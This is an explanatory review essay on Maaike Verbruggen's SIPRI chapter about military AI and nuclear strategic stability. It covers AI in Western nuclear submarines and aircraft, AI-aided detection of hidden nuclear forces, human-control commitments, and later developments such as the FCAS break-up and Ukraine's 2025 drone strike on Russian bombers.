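# Maaike Verbruggen's chapter in SIPRI's series on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk

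## What Verbruggen wrote for the SIPRI series

*The extensive role of artificial intelligence in military transformation* is a six-page chapter by Maaike Verbruggen, a Dutch researcher on military technology and arms control. It covers how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) and how that affects the risk of nuclear war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body that studies conflict, armaments and disarmament, published it in April 2020 in the third of three edited volumes on AI and nuclear weapons. Verbruggen writes about the United States and its European allies. She gives about a page to the submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons and most of the rest to forces that carry none, because she thinks AI in those forces can also upset the balance between nuclear powers.

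Verbruggen studied history and sociology in Nijmegen and peace and conflict studies in Oslo. She worked at SIPRI as a research assistant from 2016 to 2017, mainly on autonomous weapons and drones, according to SIPRI's profile *Maaike Verbruggen*. She then moved to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel for a doctorate on what drives and hinders military innovation in AI. An undated page from the university's Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy, CSDS's *Maaike Verbruggen*, still describes her as a PhD researcher. The Flemish register of researchers, researchportal.be's *Maaike Verbruggen*, lists her as a member of the university's Brussels School of Governance from 2021 to 31 December 2023. Neither page records a finished thesis or a post elsewhere.

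### Three volumes and a final report

SIPRI ran the project behind the series for two years with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It held a workshop in each of three regions and published a volume from each. Vincent Boulanin (2019) edited the first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, which has 14 Euro-Atlantic contributors and came out a year after a workshop in Stockholm in May 2018. Lora Saalman (2019) edited the East Asian volume, which has the same title and came out in October 2019 after a workshop in Beijing. Petr Topychkanov (2020) edited the South Asian volume after a workshop in Colombo in February 2019. The three editors and two SIPRI colleagues closed the series with a final report in June 2020.

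The organisers suspected from the start that AI would affect nuclear relations differently in each region, and the books differ. Boulanin's contributors worried most that armed forces would overlook the limits of current AI. Saalman's East Asian authors tended to see AI as a way for weaker states to catch up and for stronger ones to pull further ahead. India and Pakistan had few military applications of AI. Topychkanov's contributors did not endorse the view that AI could cause a nuclear war in South Asia in the foreseeable future, though most thought it could affect strategic stability.

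Verbruggen wrote one chapter in the series, chapter 2 of the South Asian volume. She is not among the 14 contributors to the Euro-Atlantic volume or the 13 authors listed at the end of the East Asian volume.

Verbruggen's chapter on Western forces is an odd fit for a volume on South Asia. Topychkanov explains that his volume also covers countries that matter to the region as a source of threat, or of technology and ideas, so her chapter appears alongside one on Russia and two on India. In his conclusions, he offers the transparency she describes in the Euro-Atlantic region as an example for South Asia to follow. That is a generous reading, since she has no passage on transparency, but her 25 footnotes to public sources do show how much Western governments let outsiders learn. One cites a French parliamentary hearing of June 2019 with the admiral in charge of the country's missile submarines.

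The series also cites an earlier SIPRI report, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Verbruggen wrote with Boulanin in 2017. Boulanin cites it in the introduction to his volume, among works on lethal autonomous weapon systems and the intergovernmental talks about them. Kritika Roy, an analyst at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, takes her definitions of autonomy and machine learning from it in her chapter on India, which follows Verbruggen's in the South Asian volume. The report defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human intervention, using its sensors and programming. It defines machine learning as a way of making software in which engineers build a system that can learn and then teach it what to do.

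Autonomy and machine learning do not always occur together. A missile that steers itself by rules a programmer wrote out in full has autonomy but no machine learning. A program that has learned from thousands of photographs to pick out missile trucks uses machine learning, but it has little autonomy if it passes its finds to an analyst. Verbruggen's chapter covers both under the single word AI, which she does not define. The volumes share a very wide definition of AI as a catch-all term for computing techniques that solve problems which only human thought could solve before. "AI" in her chapter can therefore mean planning software from around 1990 or a modern image classifier, so it helps to check whether each example involves autonomy or machine learning.

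### The nuclear terms

Verbruggen assumes readers know the vocabulary of nuclear strategy. A **first strike** is an attack that aims to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary has used nuclear weapons. **Counterforce** attacks target an adversary's weapons and launchers rather than its cities. **Second-strike capability** is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Many states rely for this on **ballistic missile submarines** (SSBNs), which are nuclear-powered, carry nuclear-armed ballistic missiles and survive by staying hidden.

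Suppose A and B are hostile states. B keeps 50 missiles in silos whose positions A knows, and another 16 aboard one submarine at sea. Even if A struck first and, with improbable luck, destroyed every silo, B would still have the submarine's 16 missiles, each of which could destroy a city. A's leaders can work out beforehand that nothing they gained would be worth that loss, so they don't attack. B can also wait during a crisis, even after an ambiguous radar warning, because it would still be able to retaliate.

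If A now has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking the submarine, the chance of retaliation after a first strike falls from near certainty to one in ten. Striking first would still be an appalling gamble in peacetime, but it may look different in a crisis. If A's leaders come to think that B is about to fire anyway, they will compare a one-in-ten chance of losing 16 cities with a much higher chance of losing up to 66. B's leaders can make the same calculation, which gives them a reason to launch before they lose the submarine. A's improved ability to find submarines has created this danger without anyone building a new nuclear weapon.

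**Strategic stability** is a situation in which each nuclear-armed state is confident that no adversary can undermine its nuclear deterrent. Boulanin took this definition from the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, and the later volumes kept it. Because stability depends on confidence, a state that merely believes an adversary can find its nuclear-armed submarine has the same reason to fire early as if the adversary really could. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy makes this point in Boulanin's volume, where he calls for nuclear powers to communicate clearly about their AI capabilities.

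The full definition covers conventional, cyber and other means of undermining a deterrent as well as nuclear ones. Verbruggen's chapter depends almost entirely on the definition including non-nuclear means. Topychkanov mentions a narrower notion, first-strike stability, in which neither side has a reason to strike first or expects the other to do so. He thinks it may suit South Asia better. Verbruggen's argument also holds under this notion, since A's better sonar in the example damages stability in both senses.

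**Nuclear command, control and communications** (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders and remain under control. **Early warning** means the satellites, radars and analysis that detect an incoming missile attack. Some of this equipment also serves conventional forces. This overlap is called **entanglement**, and it can make an attack on nuclear systems look like an attack on conventional ones, or the reverse. For example, if A jams a satellite to cut off B's army, and the same satellite carries B's nuclear launch orders, B may be unable to tell which A meant to disrupt.

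### Premises and thesis

Verbruggen describes AI as a general-purpose technology that is built into other systems, such as a sonar, a bomber or a planning program, where it adds functions or improves existing ones. She infers that military AI research extends far beyond the flagship AI projects, because much of it takes place within ordinary weapons projects. This also makes military AI hard to count and presumably hard to regulate, since there is no separate class of object for a treaty to cover.

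She also denies that the military use of AI is a revolution. Armed forces have had software to support command decisions for decades. Other contributors support her account of the history. In Boulanin's volume, John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research traces nuclear-armed states' interest in AI back to the 1960s, when they hoped it could help them maintain their ability to retaliate. SIPRI published a book on arms and AI in 1987. Topychkanov quotes a speech from about the same time in which an Indian minister told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command and control systems were "in danger of becoming increasingly automated".

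Verbruggen thinks AI has improved and will play a growing part in daily operations. This modest premise is slightly at odds with the "military transformation" in the title, unless many small improvements add up to a large one. Whether they do depends on the particular uses.

Verbruggen deals with the familiar risks of military AI in a single sentence. Operators may trust a machine too much or too little. Roy retells the standard example in her own chapter. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, trusted his instincts over the machine's information and correctly declared a false alarm. An officer with more faith in the computer could have passed the warning on as real. Too little trust is also dangerous, because an officer who has learned to disregard alarms will also disregard a true one.

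Handovers between machine and human are another problem. A crew may let a system run itself for hours and then have to take over when things go wrong, which is when the crew knows least about what the system has been doing. Verbruggen also lists cyber security weaknesses, which let an attacker tamper with the software, and algorithmic bias, which can arise when training data represent the world badly. She cites John Hawley's 2017 report on the Patriot air defence system and a United Nations primer on algorithmic bias.

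Her list leaves out the failing that Boulanin's contributors stressed most, which is that machine-learning systems are brittle. They may break down when a task or environment differs slightly from those in their training, and people find it hard to explain why. An adversary can exploit this, sometimes with a simple trick on a sensor. Readers interested in what happens when military AI fails will learn more from the first volume than from Verbruggen's chapter.

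But failure plays a small part in her argument. She worries mostly about AI that works as intended, like State A's sonar in the example above, which finds the submarine. This matters for policy because better testing makes a system less likely to fail, and having a human confirm every launch order protects against a faulty computer, but neither measure would help State B hide its submarine again.

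Verbruggen argues that the impact of AI on strategic stability "goes far beyond its integration into nuclear weapons alone". Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich had already concluded, in Boulanin's earlier volume in the series, that conventional uses of AI were a greater concern than nuclear ones. Horowitz worries that a nuclear-armed state that doubts its second-strike capability, and fears being outpaced in a conventional war, has an incentive to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, or even to strike first. Sauer adds that opposing autonomous systems could interact and escalate a fight within a split second.

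Verbruggen's chapter has a broader scope than either of theirs. She also points out that states without nuclear weapons develop many of the same non-nuclear systems, and that AI is easier to obtain than nuclear technology. An agreement among the nuclear powers about AI in their nuclear weapons would therefore not cover most of what she describes. Topychkanov's summary of her chapter somewhat obscures this. He writes that advances in detection, precision and speed risk faster escalation "when applied to nuclear weapons", whereas her conclusions concern non-nuclear technologies that endanger an adversary's nuclear forces or hurry the people in charge of them.

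When Verbruggen first states her thesis, she infers a wide effect on stability from AI's wide range of possible applications, which does not follow. An army might use AI to schedule truck repairs without making any nuclear power feel less secure. For a use to matter to stability, there must be some way for it to affect an adversary's nuclear forces or the leaders who would order them to fire. Verbruggen describes such ways in the second half of the chapter, where she sorts the non-nuclear uses of AI into five groups: detection, precision, speed, military decision-making, and access to domains that are hard to reach, such as the deep sea, the Arctic and outer space.

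## AI in Western submarines and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons

Verbruggen covers seven programmes for vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Three are classes of ballistic missile submarine: the French SNLE 3G, the British Dreadnought and the American Columbia. The other four are aircraft: the American B-21 bomber, B-2 bomber and F-35 fighter, and the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which France was then planning with Germany. She expects AI to play "a significant role" in the submarines and writes that the aircraft use it extensively. Both claims are plausible, but she offers little evidence for either.

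### The submarines

Verbruggen names the same functions for all three classes: navigation and control, and better underwater detection. Neither involves firing the missiles. Navigation software helps a crew hold course and depth without coming up for a satellite fix, which could reveal the submarine's position. On a missile submarine, detection mostly means hearing a hostile vessel approach early enough to evade it.

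That second function affects strategic stability in a way she does not discuss. If State B's submarine hears State A's hunters sooner, A is less likely to sink it, and B can more safely wait in a crisis. AI aboard the submarine would then make B's second-strike capability more secure. In the SIPRI project's final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) allow for such an effect, writing that a weaker power able to improve its own nuclear forces with AI might redress an imbalance and so strengthen stability. The hunters can also use AI, which Verbruggen discusses later in the chapter.

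Verbruggen cites two general studies to support what she says about AI in the three submarine classes, Bryan Clark's 2015 report on undersea warfare for an American think tank and a 2018 Indian paper on AI in naval operations. She also cites documents about particular submarines, including the French admiral's hearing and a guide to the Dreadnought class, but only as evidence that the three countries are developing new boats.

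Better evidence for the French class appeared in February 2021, ten months after her chapter, when the French company Thales announced that it would develop the sonar for the SNLE 3G. According to ASDNews' *Thales to Provide New-generation Sonar Suite for French Navy* (2021), the new sonars would produce roughly ten times as much data as existing ones, and handling it would require AI. Monch's *Comprehensive Suite Integrating AI and Big Data Algorithms* describes the software, called ALICIA, which analyses sounds, locates and identifies their sources, classifies them and raises alerts. It is meant to reduce the operators' workload and support their decisions, so it has little autonomy. Thales planned to install the first parts on France's existing missile submarines from 2025 and to equip the SNLE 3G from 2035. This fits Verbruggen's view that AI is introduced as part of ordinary equipment.

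So Verbruggen's claim about detection holds up for France, but her claim about navigation and control has no comparable support. In Naval Group's interview *SSBN 3G*, the programme's two directors, at the shipbuilder and the French procurement agency, mention improved sonar, a new acoustic coating and a weaker magnetic signature, but not AI.

Verbruggen expected the SNLE 3G in the early 2030s, but the directors plan to launch the first boat in 2036 and deliver it at the end of 2037. They plan to deliver three more at five-year intervals, the last in about 2052. Workers cut the first steel at Cherbourg in March 2024, and the contract that covers building the first boat began in November 2025. President Emmanuel Macron has named it *L'Invincible* and said it will sail in 2036, according to Naval News' *Future French Ballistic Missile Submarines will be named Invincible-class* (2026). Much of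 the software these boats will carry does not exist yet, so anything written in 2020 about their AI was largely a forecast.

Verbruggen expected the Dreadnought in the late 2020s, but two months later Boulanin and colleagues put its entry into service in the early 2030s. They found no official information on the role that AI plays, or could play, in Britain's nuclear modernisation. They thought AI would probably play some role, because British forces already had it in other weapons. Their table on AI in the British deterrent lists, for example, the Brimstone missile, which can find a predefined target by itself, and a robotic surface boat. The table includes nothing from the Dreadnought programme and has no row for sea-launched weapons, although Britain's entire nuclear force is at sea.

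They found it difficult to determine whether AI had any part in France's nuclear modernisation, and marked its use in French sea-launched weapons as absent or unclear. Across the French forces, they found only basic rule-based automation in operational use, for a few tasks such as detecting moving targets with the infrared system on some frigates. They counted even that automation as AI, so a narrow definition cannot explain why they found so much less than Verbruggen did.

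Verbruggen dated the Columbia class to the early 2030s. The US Navy's shipbuilding review of April 2024 estimated that the first boat would be 12 to 16 months late. Her evidence for AI aboard Columbia-class submarines is the same two general studies.

In April 2020 Topychkanov summarised Verbruggen as arguing that AI "is becoming extensively integrated" into missile submarines and nuclear-capable aircraft, a stronger claim than she made about the submarines. In June he and his co-authors on the final report could not establish whether the French programme used AI. Their sections and tables on Britain and France do not cite her chapter, though their section on Russia cites Dmitry Stefanovich's chapter from the same volume. They were looking for official statements about AI in these programmes, and her chapter contains none.

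Their findings also weaken Topychkanov's case for using Western openness as an example for South Asia. Britain and France publish delivery dates and costs for their submarines, but very little about the software inside. If India and Pakistan did the same, each would learn when the other's next submarine was due, but not how well its sonar could detect other vessels.

### The aircraft

Verbruggen lists five functions of AI for the four aircraft as a group: navigation and control, taking over in an emergency, gathering and combining data for the pilot, suggesting courses of action, and coordinating with other craft. She gives no footnote for the list and does not specify which aircraft has which function. The functions almost certainly differed between aircraft, since the B-2 dates from the cold war and FCAS was still a plan.

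The functions differ considerably in how much they leave to the pilot. Emergency software can take over the controls. If a pilot blacks out in a tight turn, it can calculate that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, level the wings and pull up. This is autonomy, but it does not require machine learning. Data fusion software does not control the aircraft but changes what the pilot sees. When a radar, an infrared camera and a radio receiver each detect something in roughly the same place, the software has to work out whether they have found one aircraft or three. Other software suggests courses of action, such as a route around an enemy radar. The pilot can reject a suggestion, but may have no independent way to check the combined sensor data behind it.

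The final report offers some support for the French part of the list. Boulanin and colleagues describe a study that the French aircraft maker Dassault launched in 2018 on how a crewed aircraft could command an uncrewed "wingman", which they classed as research and development. The French armed forces also wanted speech interfaces in combat aircraft and a command system that would automatically distribute suggested targets among several weapons.

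Verbruggen expected the B-21 to be in service around 2025. It first flew in November 2023 and was still in flight testing at the end of 2025. She described the B-2 and the F-35 as already in service, and said the United States was modernising the B-2 and making the F-35 nuclear-capable. In October 2023, one version of the F-35 was certified to carry nuclear bombs.

### FCAS after the break-up

Verbruggen's account of FCAS is now out of date. She described it as a Franco-German nuclear-capable combat aircraft, due around 2040, that would fly with a swarm of drones. Macron and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, launched the project in 2017. In June 2026, Macron and the current chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to scrap the fighter (Rinke 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Dassault and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, had fought for months over control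 and specifications. The two governments also wanted different aircraft. Merz did not think Germany needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and operate from an aircraft carrier.

France plans a national successor to its Rafale fighter, the Avion de Combat du Futur. The head of the French air force, Jérôme Bellanger, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that it must carry a new hypersonic nuclear missile, the ASN4G, in 2050. He worked back from that date and concluded that the aircraft should fly conventional missions by 2040, according to Ruitenberg (2026), in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*. Verbruggen's date of 2040 therefore still holds, but for a different aircraft and only for conventional missions. To cover the 2030s, France is paying for an upgraded Rafale with drone wingmen, as Newdick (2026) reported in *France Accelerates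 Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*.

Germany has begun to receive F-35s to replace its Tornados, the aircraft assigned to carry American nuclear bombs in a NATO war. The F-35, which is also on Verbruggen's list, is taking over that nuclear role. Germany still lacks a successor to the Eurofighter. Airbus's chief executive has suggested joining the British, Japanese and Italian fighter project, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026).

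The two governments still want to keep the "combat cloud", the network meant to link aircraft, drones and other equipment. A German official called this "nervous system" the actual core of FCAS, according to the AFP report in Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*. Bellanger also wants to continue working on it with Germany. So the coordination with other platforms that Verbruggen described is still planned, even though the joint fighter she linked it to has been abandoned. The network could also create entanglement. If the new French fighter relied on it for nuclear missions, an enemy jamming German drones might unintentionally disrupt French nuclear forces.

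Verbruggen's remark about the swarm should have been more cautious. The machines in a swarm coordinate among themselves, so one person can direct the group without steering each member. A pilot who gives orders to two or three drone wingmen individually does not have a swarm. Verbruggen knew the difficulties well. When the chapter came out, she had recently written about the challenges of keeping human control over swarms, and in 2021 she published "Drone swarms: coming (sometime) to a war near you. Just not today." in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article is consistent with the chapter, since FCAS was two decades away, but someone who read only the chapter could easily think that swarm technology was ready and designers only had to install it.

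### Crewed aircraft and human decisions

Verbruggen reports that both the B-21 and FCAS would be able to fly without a crew, but that France and the United States had stated that all nuclear missions would be crewed "for now". For France she cites a 2018 news report. For the United States she cites a 2016 opinion article by Kelley Sayler and Paul Scharre, "The B-21 Bomber should be unmanned on day 1", which is weaker evidence than a statement by the US Air Force would have been. The words "for now" matter because a government with an optionally crewed bomber could easily reverse the policy, since it would not need to build a new aircraft.

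A crew in the cockpit and a human decision to use nuclear weapons are also separate safeguards. After someone decides to strike, the order passes through nuclear command, control and communications to the crew, who check it, fly to the target and release the weapon. Putting people aboard guarantees human involvement only in these last steps. If a president gave the order because of a faulty computer warning, the crew would probably have no way of knowing. Conversely, people can keep full control over the decision to launch a ballistic missile, even though it has nobody aboard.

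Crews still have some value because they can turn back when ordered to and may notice that something is wrong. An uncrewed bomber that loses its radio link has to follow its programming, whatever has changed since take-off. But a crew that sees the battle through fused data and chooses among suggested courses of action depends heavily on software, even if humans operate all the controls.

Nuclear-armed states have made broader promises about human control, and their wording varies. Speaking of weapons in general, Macron said in 2018 that a machine could prepare everything but that the "go or no-go decision should be a human decision", because somebody had to be responsible. Boulanin and colleagues point out that France also defined the autonomous weapons it opposed very narrowly, as weapons that could move, adapt, select a target and fire, all without any human intervention or validation.

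Russia's position in the same period allowed machines much more freedom. Its diplomats held the human who operates or programs a weapon responsible for it, and doubted that anyone could define how much human control was enough. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that Russia did not consider direct supervision necessary. They connect this with the strategic systems Russia was developing, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear weapon. By the Russian standard, a person who had programmed Poseidon months earlier could count as the human responsible for it.

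SIPRI researchers found in October 2025 that states agree on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons but not on its meaning. Two earlier commitments, for example, differ in what they cover. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which include at least some of the work of collecting and interpreting warnings. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that commitment even if software collected and interpreted all the warnings and a president had a few minutes to say yes or no.

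## How AI could expose hidden nuclear forces to attack

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches does little to protect a state whose adversary can find and destroy its missiles first. Verbruggen discusses this danger under three of her five groups (detection, precision and access to remote places), but the steps of her argument build on one another. AI sifts and combines data from many sensors, which makes submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to find. More precise conventional weapons can then hit them. Their owner becomes less confident that it could retaliate. The stronger side may then be tempted to strike first, or the weaker side may fear that it must "use it or lose it".

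The chain can break at any link, and Verbruggen spends little of her page or so on it explaining how the technology works.

### Finding submarines

Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that navies have enough good sensors to hunt submarines but struggle to sort the data. Verbruggen also expects AI to help most with the data, and she names three kinds of sensing that could benefit.

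Low-frequency active sonar sends out pulses of sound and picks up their echoes. Low-frequency sound travels far under water, but it also bounces off the seabed and the surface, so software has to pick one faint echo out of many. The pulses also reveal the sender. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) says a submarine can generally hear them from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine. Navies can place silent receivers far from the transmitter, but the pulses still alert the submarine to the search.

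Ambient noise, the background sound of ships, waves and animals, usually helps a submarine hide. In principle it can also expose one, because the hull reflects or blocks some of the sound, and a large array of underwater microphones with enough computing power might detect the disturbance.

Some sensors detect submarines by means other than sound. Verbruggen mentions bouncing laser light off underwater objects. Magnetometers measure how a steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, but Stefanick puts their range at about 1,000 metres. Some people claim that new quantum devices could work at 6 kilometres. Because the distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, these devices would have to detect a signal more than 200 times weaker than at 1,000 metres. Radar satellites can sometimes detect a submarine's effect on the sea surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that they can reliably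 follow one that stays deep and moves slowly.

AI could combine faint signs of a submarine, such as a quiet sound and a slight magnetic disturbance in the same place, which together are stronger evidence than either alone. Verbruggen adds that AI can help map the seabed and track currents. Both affect how sound travels, so knowing more about them helps searchers decide where to listen.

### Finding and hitting launchers on land

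For land-based forces, Verbruggen's main example is satellite imagery. Change-detection software lines up two pictures of the same place, filters out differences caused by shadows or seasons, and flags the rest, such as a new tunnel entrance or a missile truck that has left its shelter. Analysts then have far fewer places to check. She cites a 2018 Reuters report on a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles.

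The attacker still has to hit what it finds. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes that a missile might take to arrive. So the attacker must either keep watching the truck and send corrections to the missile in flight, or use a missile that can recognise the truck by itself. Verbruggen expects AI to improve target tracking, even when both weapon and target are moving. She thinks this would also let navies fire anti-submarine weapons from further away.

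Silos don't move, and adversaries generally know where they are, but concrete and steel protect them. Verbruggen writes that attackers have so far needed nuclear weapons to break through, and that greater precision could let conventional weapons do it. Precision can partly replace explosive power because the distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its power. Halving the miss distance therefore has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful. By this rule, half a tonne of high explosive would have to land nearly 60 times closer than a 100-kiloton nuclear warhead to produce the same blast pressure at the silo.

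A missile could land closer to its target by comparing its camera's view with a stored picture of the target, even if the enemy jammed satellite navigation. But Verbruggen names no conventional missile that can destroy a silo, and her source on hardened launchers is a 2014 report, which predates most of the recent progress in machine learning.

### The Arctic and the seabed

Some places have protected nuclear forces because people could hardly operate there. Verbruggen argues that uncrewed vehicles with AI can work on the seabed under and around the Arctic ice, and that uncrewed sensors can monitor ships, aircraft and submarines in the region. Autonomy matters under the ice because radio barely penetrates seawater, so a vehicle has to navigate and choose what to investigate without help. Russia has the most to lose because it keeps a significant part of its missile submarine fleet in the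 Arctic.

But Russia can use the same technology in the Arctic, and it would be operating closer to home. Verbruggen counts easier access to the Arctic only as a danger to the forces hiding there. Stefanick expects Russia's northern submarines to stay mainly in the Barents and Kara Seas, in areas called bastions that Russian ships, aircraft and attack submarines defend. Russia has also been developing a network of seabed sensors called Harmony, reportedly with a control centre on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It can install and repair this equipment near its own coast more easily than NATO can. Underwater drones generally lack a submarine's endurance, so NATO's would have to pass these sensors often on their way in and out. Shipping has also raised the background noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in intensity, which makes quiet submarines harder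 to hear.

### What a disarming strike would take

Better detection can still leave a state far from able to carry out a disarming strike, as a simple example that is not from Verbruggen's chapter shows. Suppose State B has 20 mobile launchers and State A has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If A's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, its chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of nuclear retaliation.

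To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, A would need about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one. That chance has to account for every step, from finding a launcher to destroying it. If A finds 95 per cent of the launchers and hits 95 per cent of those it finds, it hits only about 90 per cent overall.

A could also fire two missiles at each launcher. If the misses come from unreliable engines, a second missile with the same 90 per cent chance of a hit raises the total to 99 per cent. The second missile does not help if A has the wrong location, because both are aimed at the same wrong place.

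Mistakes about location may also affect many launchers at once, especially if A uses one AI system to find them all. B might, for example, discover a camouflage net that fools A's image classifier. In the extreme case, A's system has a 90 per cent chance of working against all 20 launchers and a 10 per cent chance of failing against all of them. Each launcher still has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed, and an average of two still survive. But A's chance of complete success rises from 12 to 90 per cent, and if the system fails, all 20 launchers can fire back. A's leaders would have trouble estimating these odds, because they cannot test the classifier against tricks that B is saving for a war.

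B's protection in this example comes largely from numbers, which some real states lack. Verbruggen writes that Russia, Britain and the United States rely on missile submarines for their second-strike capability. She omits France, although she has just described its next class of submarine. The omission matters because Britain and France are the most exposed of the four. Each has only four missile submarines, according to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), and may have just one at sea. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying that submarine would have the same chance of destroying everything on patrol. France would still have its nuclear-armed aircraft, but Britain has no other nuclear force.

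### Whether the oceans are becoming transparent

Researchers disagree about whether submarines can stay hidden. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that the task of countering future detection technology "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, a London university, suggested in September 2025 that the oceans could become transparent to sensors by the 2030s, as AI directs the search and predicts where submarines will go.

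A Chinese study from August 2025 seemed to support them. Meng Hao and colleagues at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute simulated an AI system that combined data from sonar buoys, underwater microphones and measurements of temperature and salinity. The South China Morning Post reported that the system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. But the simulation assumed several layers of connected sensors. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* concludes that such a system would be useful mainly in narrow straits and waters China already controls, and that the study does not show that the necessary network exists. Erickson (2026) similarly finds that China is building layered detection inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, but that its abilities beyond the chain are much more limited. Such a network threatens American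 attack submarines near China, but American missile submarines can stay in the open ocean.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improves submarine detection. He calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Verbruggen does not name passive sonar among the methods that AI could improve.

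The physics of the ocean explains much of this. Stefanick cites Chinese naval researchers who estimated that a large American seabed array could detect a slow submarine near the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa, from 5 to 63 kilometres away, depending on the conditions and the method. The strait is 250 kilometres wide. Submarines can be so quiet that even other submarines miss them. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Warmer seas may help submarines hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that acoustic detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it covers.

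Searchers who hear a submarine must still locate it. Finabel (2026) reports that the American seabed network of the Cold War, at its best, placed a submarine within a circle about 97 kilometres in radius. Aircraft then had to search that area, which is almost the size of Belgium.

False detections make the search harder. A program that scans a large area decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and one in a million is a false alarm, it still produces 24 false alarms a day, and someone has to check them. Making the program less sensitive reduces false alarms but also misses more real submarines. Stefanick stresses that better AI can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it.

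The submarine also moves during the search and may enter an area the hunter has just checked. In Stefanick's simplest model, reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding one moving submarine takes about three times as long as sweeping the whole area once, and reaching 99 per cent takes more than four times as long.

Decoys make the search longer still. Russia appears to be developing an underwater drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres. AI could generate more convincing false sounds, although a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine already works fairly well. Meanwhile, the defender is using sensors, whose data AI can also process, to search for the hunter, and is more likely to find it the longer it stays. Stefanick therefore expects that over the next 20 years new technology will protect missile submarines more than it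 threatens them.

Stefanick's case is strong for the open ocean but weaker for a submarine leaving port, because a hunter waiting outside does not have to search. American attack submarines followed Soviet missile submarines this way during the cold war, without modern AI. They could do so because they were much quieter, an advantage that Stefanick thinks is very unlikely to return against Russia or China. Verbruggen is right that concealment can fail, but the evidence since 2020 gives little reason to expect AI to defeat it at sea.

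### When belief is enough

Verbruggen cites Rickli for the link between better detection and a first strike. He thought autonomy combined with data from many sensors would be AI's main short-term threat to nuclear deterrence. He also described underwater drones that might chase missile submarines, but warned that "the technology is not yet mature", a caveat Verbruggen leaves out.

He argued that mistaken beliefs can also destabilise, citing a March 2018 speech in which Vladimir Putin boasted of fast, quiet underwater drones with hardly any weaknesses. Outsiders cannot easily check such claims. The Chinese simulation is a more recent example, and DW suggests that news of such studies may serve partly as psychological warfare. A government that took the 5 per cent figure literally might put its forces on higher alert even though nobody had built the network.

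Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, accepts that such perceptions are dangerous but argues that the danger is limited, because no attacker can be certain that a first strike will destroy everything, and so the fear of retaliation remains. That should restrain State A in the example above, whose leaders would be mad to gamble on a 12 per cent chance. It reassures State B less, because B has to worry about how A rates its own chances. Even so, B has a strong reason to wait if it expects a few launchers to survive, because firing first would make a nuclear war certain. The "use it or lose it" fear is therefore most plausible for a state that has few weapons or thinks it could lose all of them at once.

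### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine showed that a state without nuclear weapons can destroy part of a nuclear force. Its security service had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries, which unwitting Russian drivers parked near air bases. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

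Ukraine said it used 117 drones to damage or destroy 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites lower open-source estimates of at least 22 aircraft damaged or destroyed, and preliminary assessments that at least 11 bombers were destroyed. Russia had about 126 strategic bombers, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*, so 11 would be roughly 9 per cent of the fleet.

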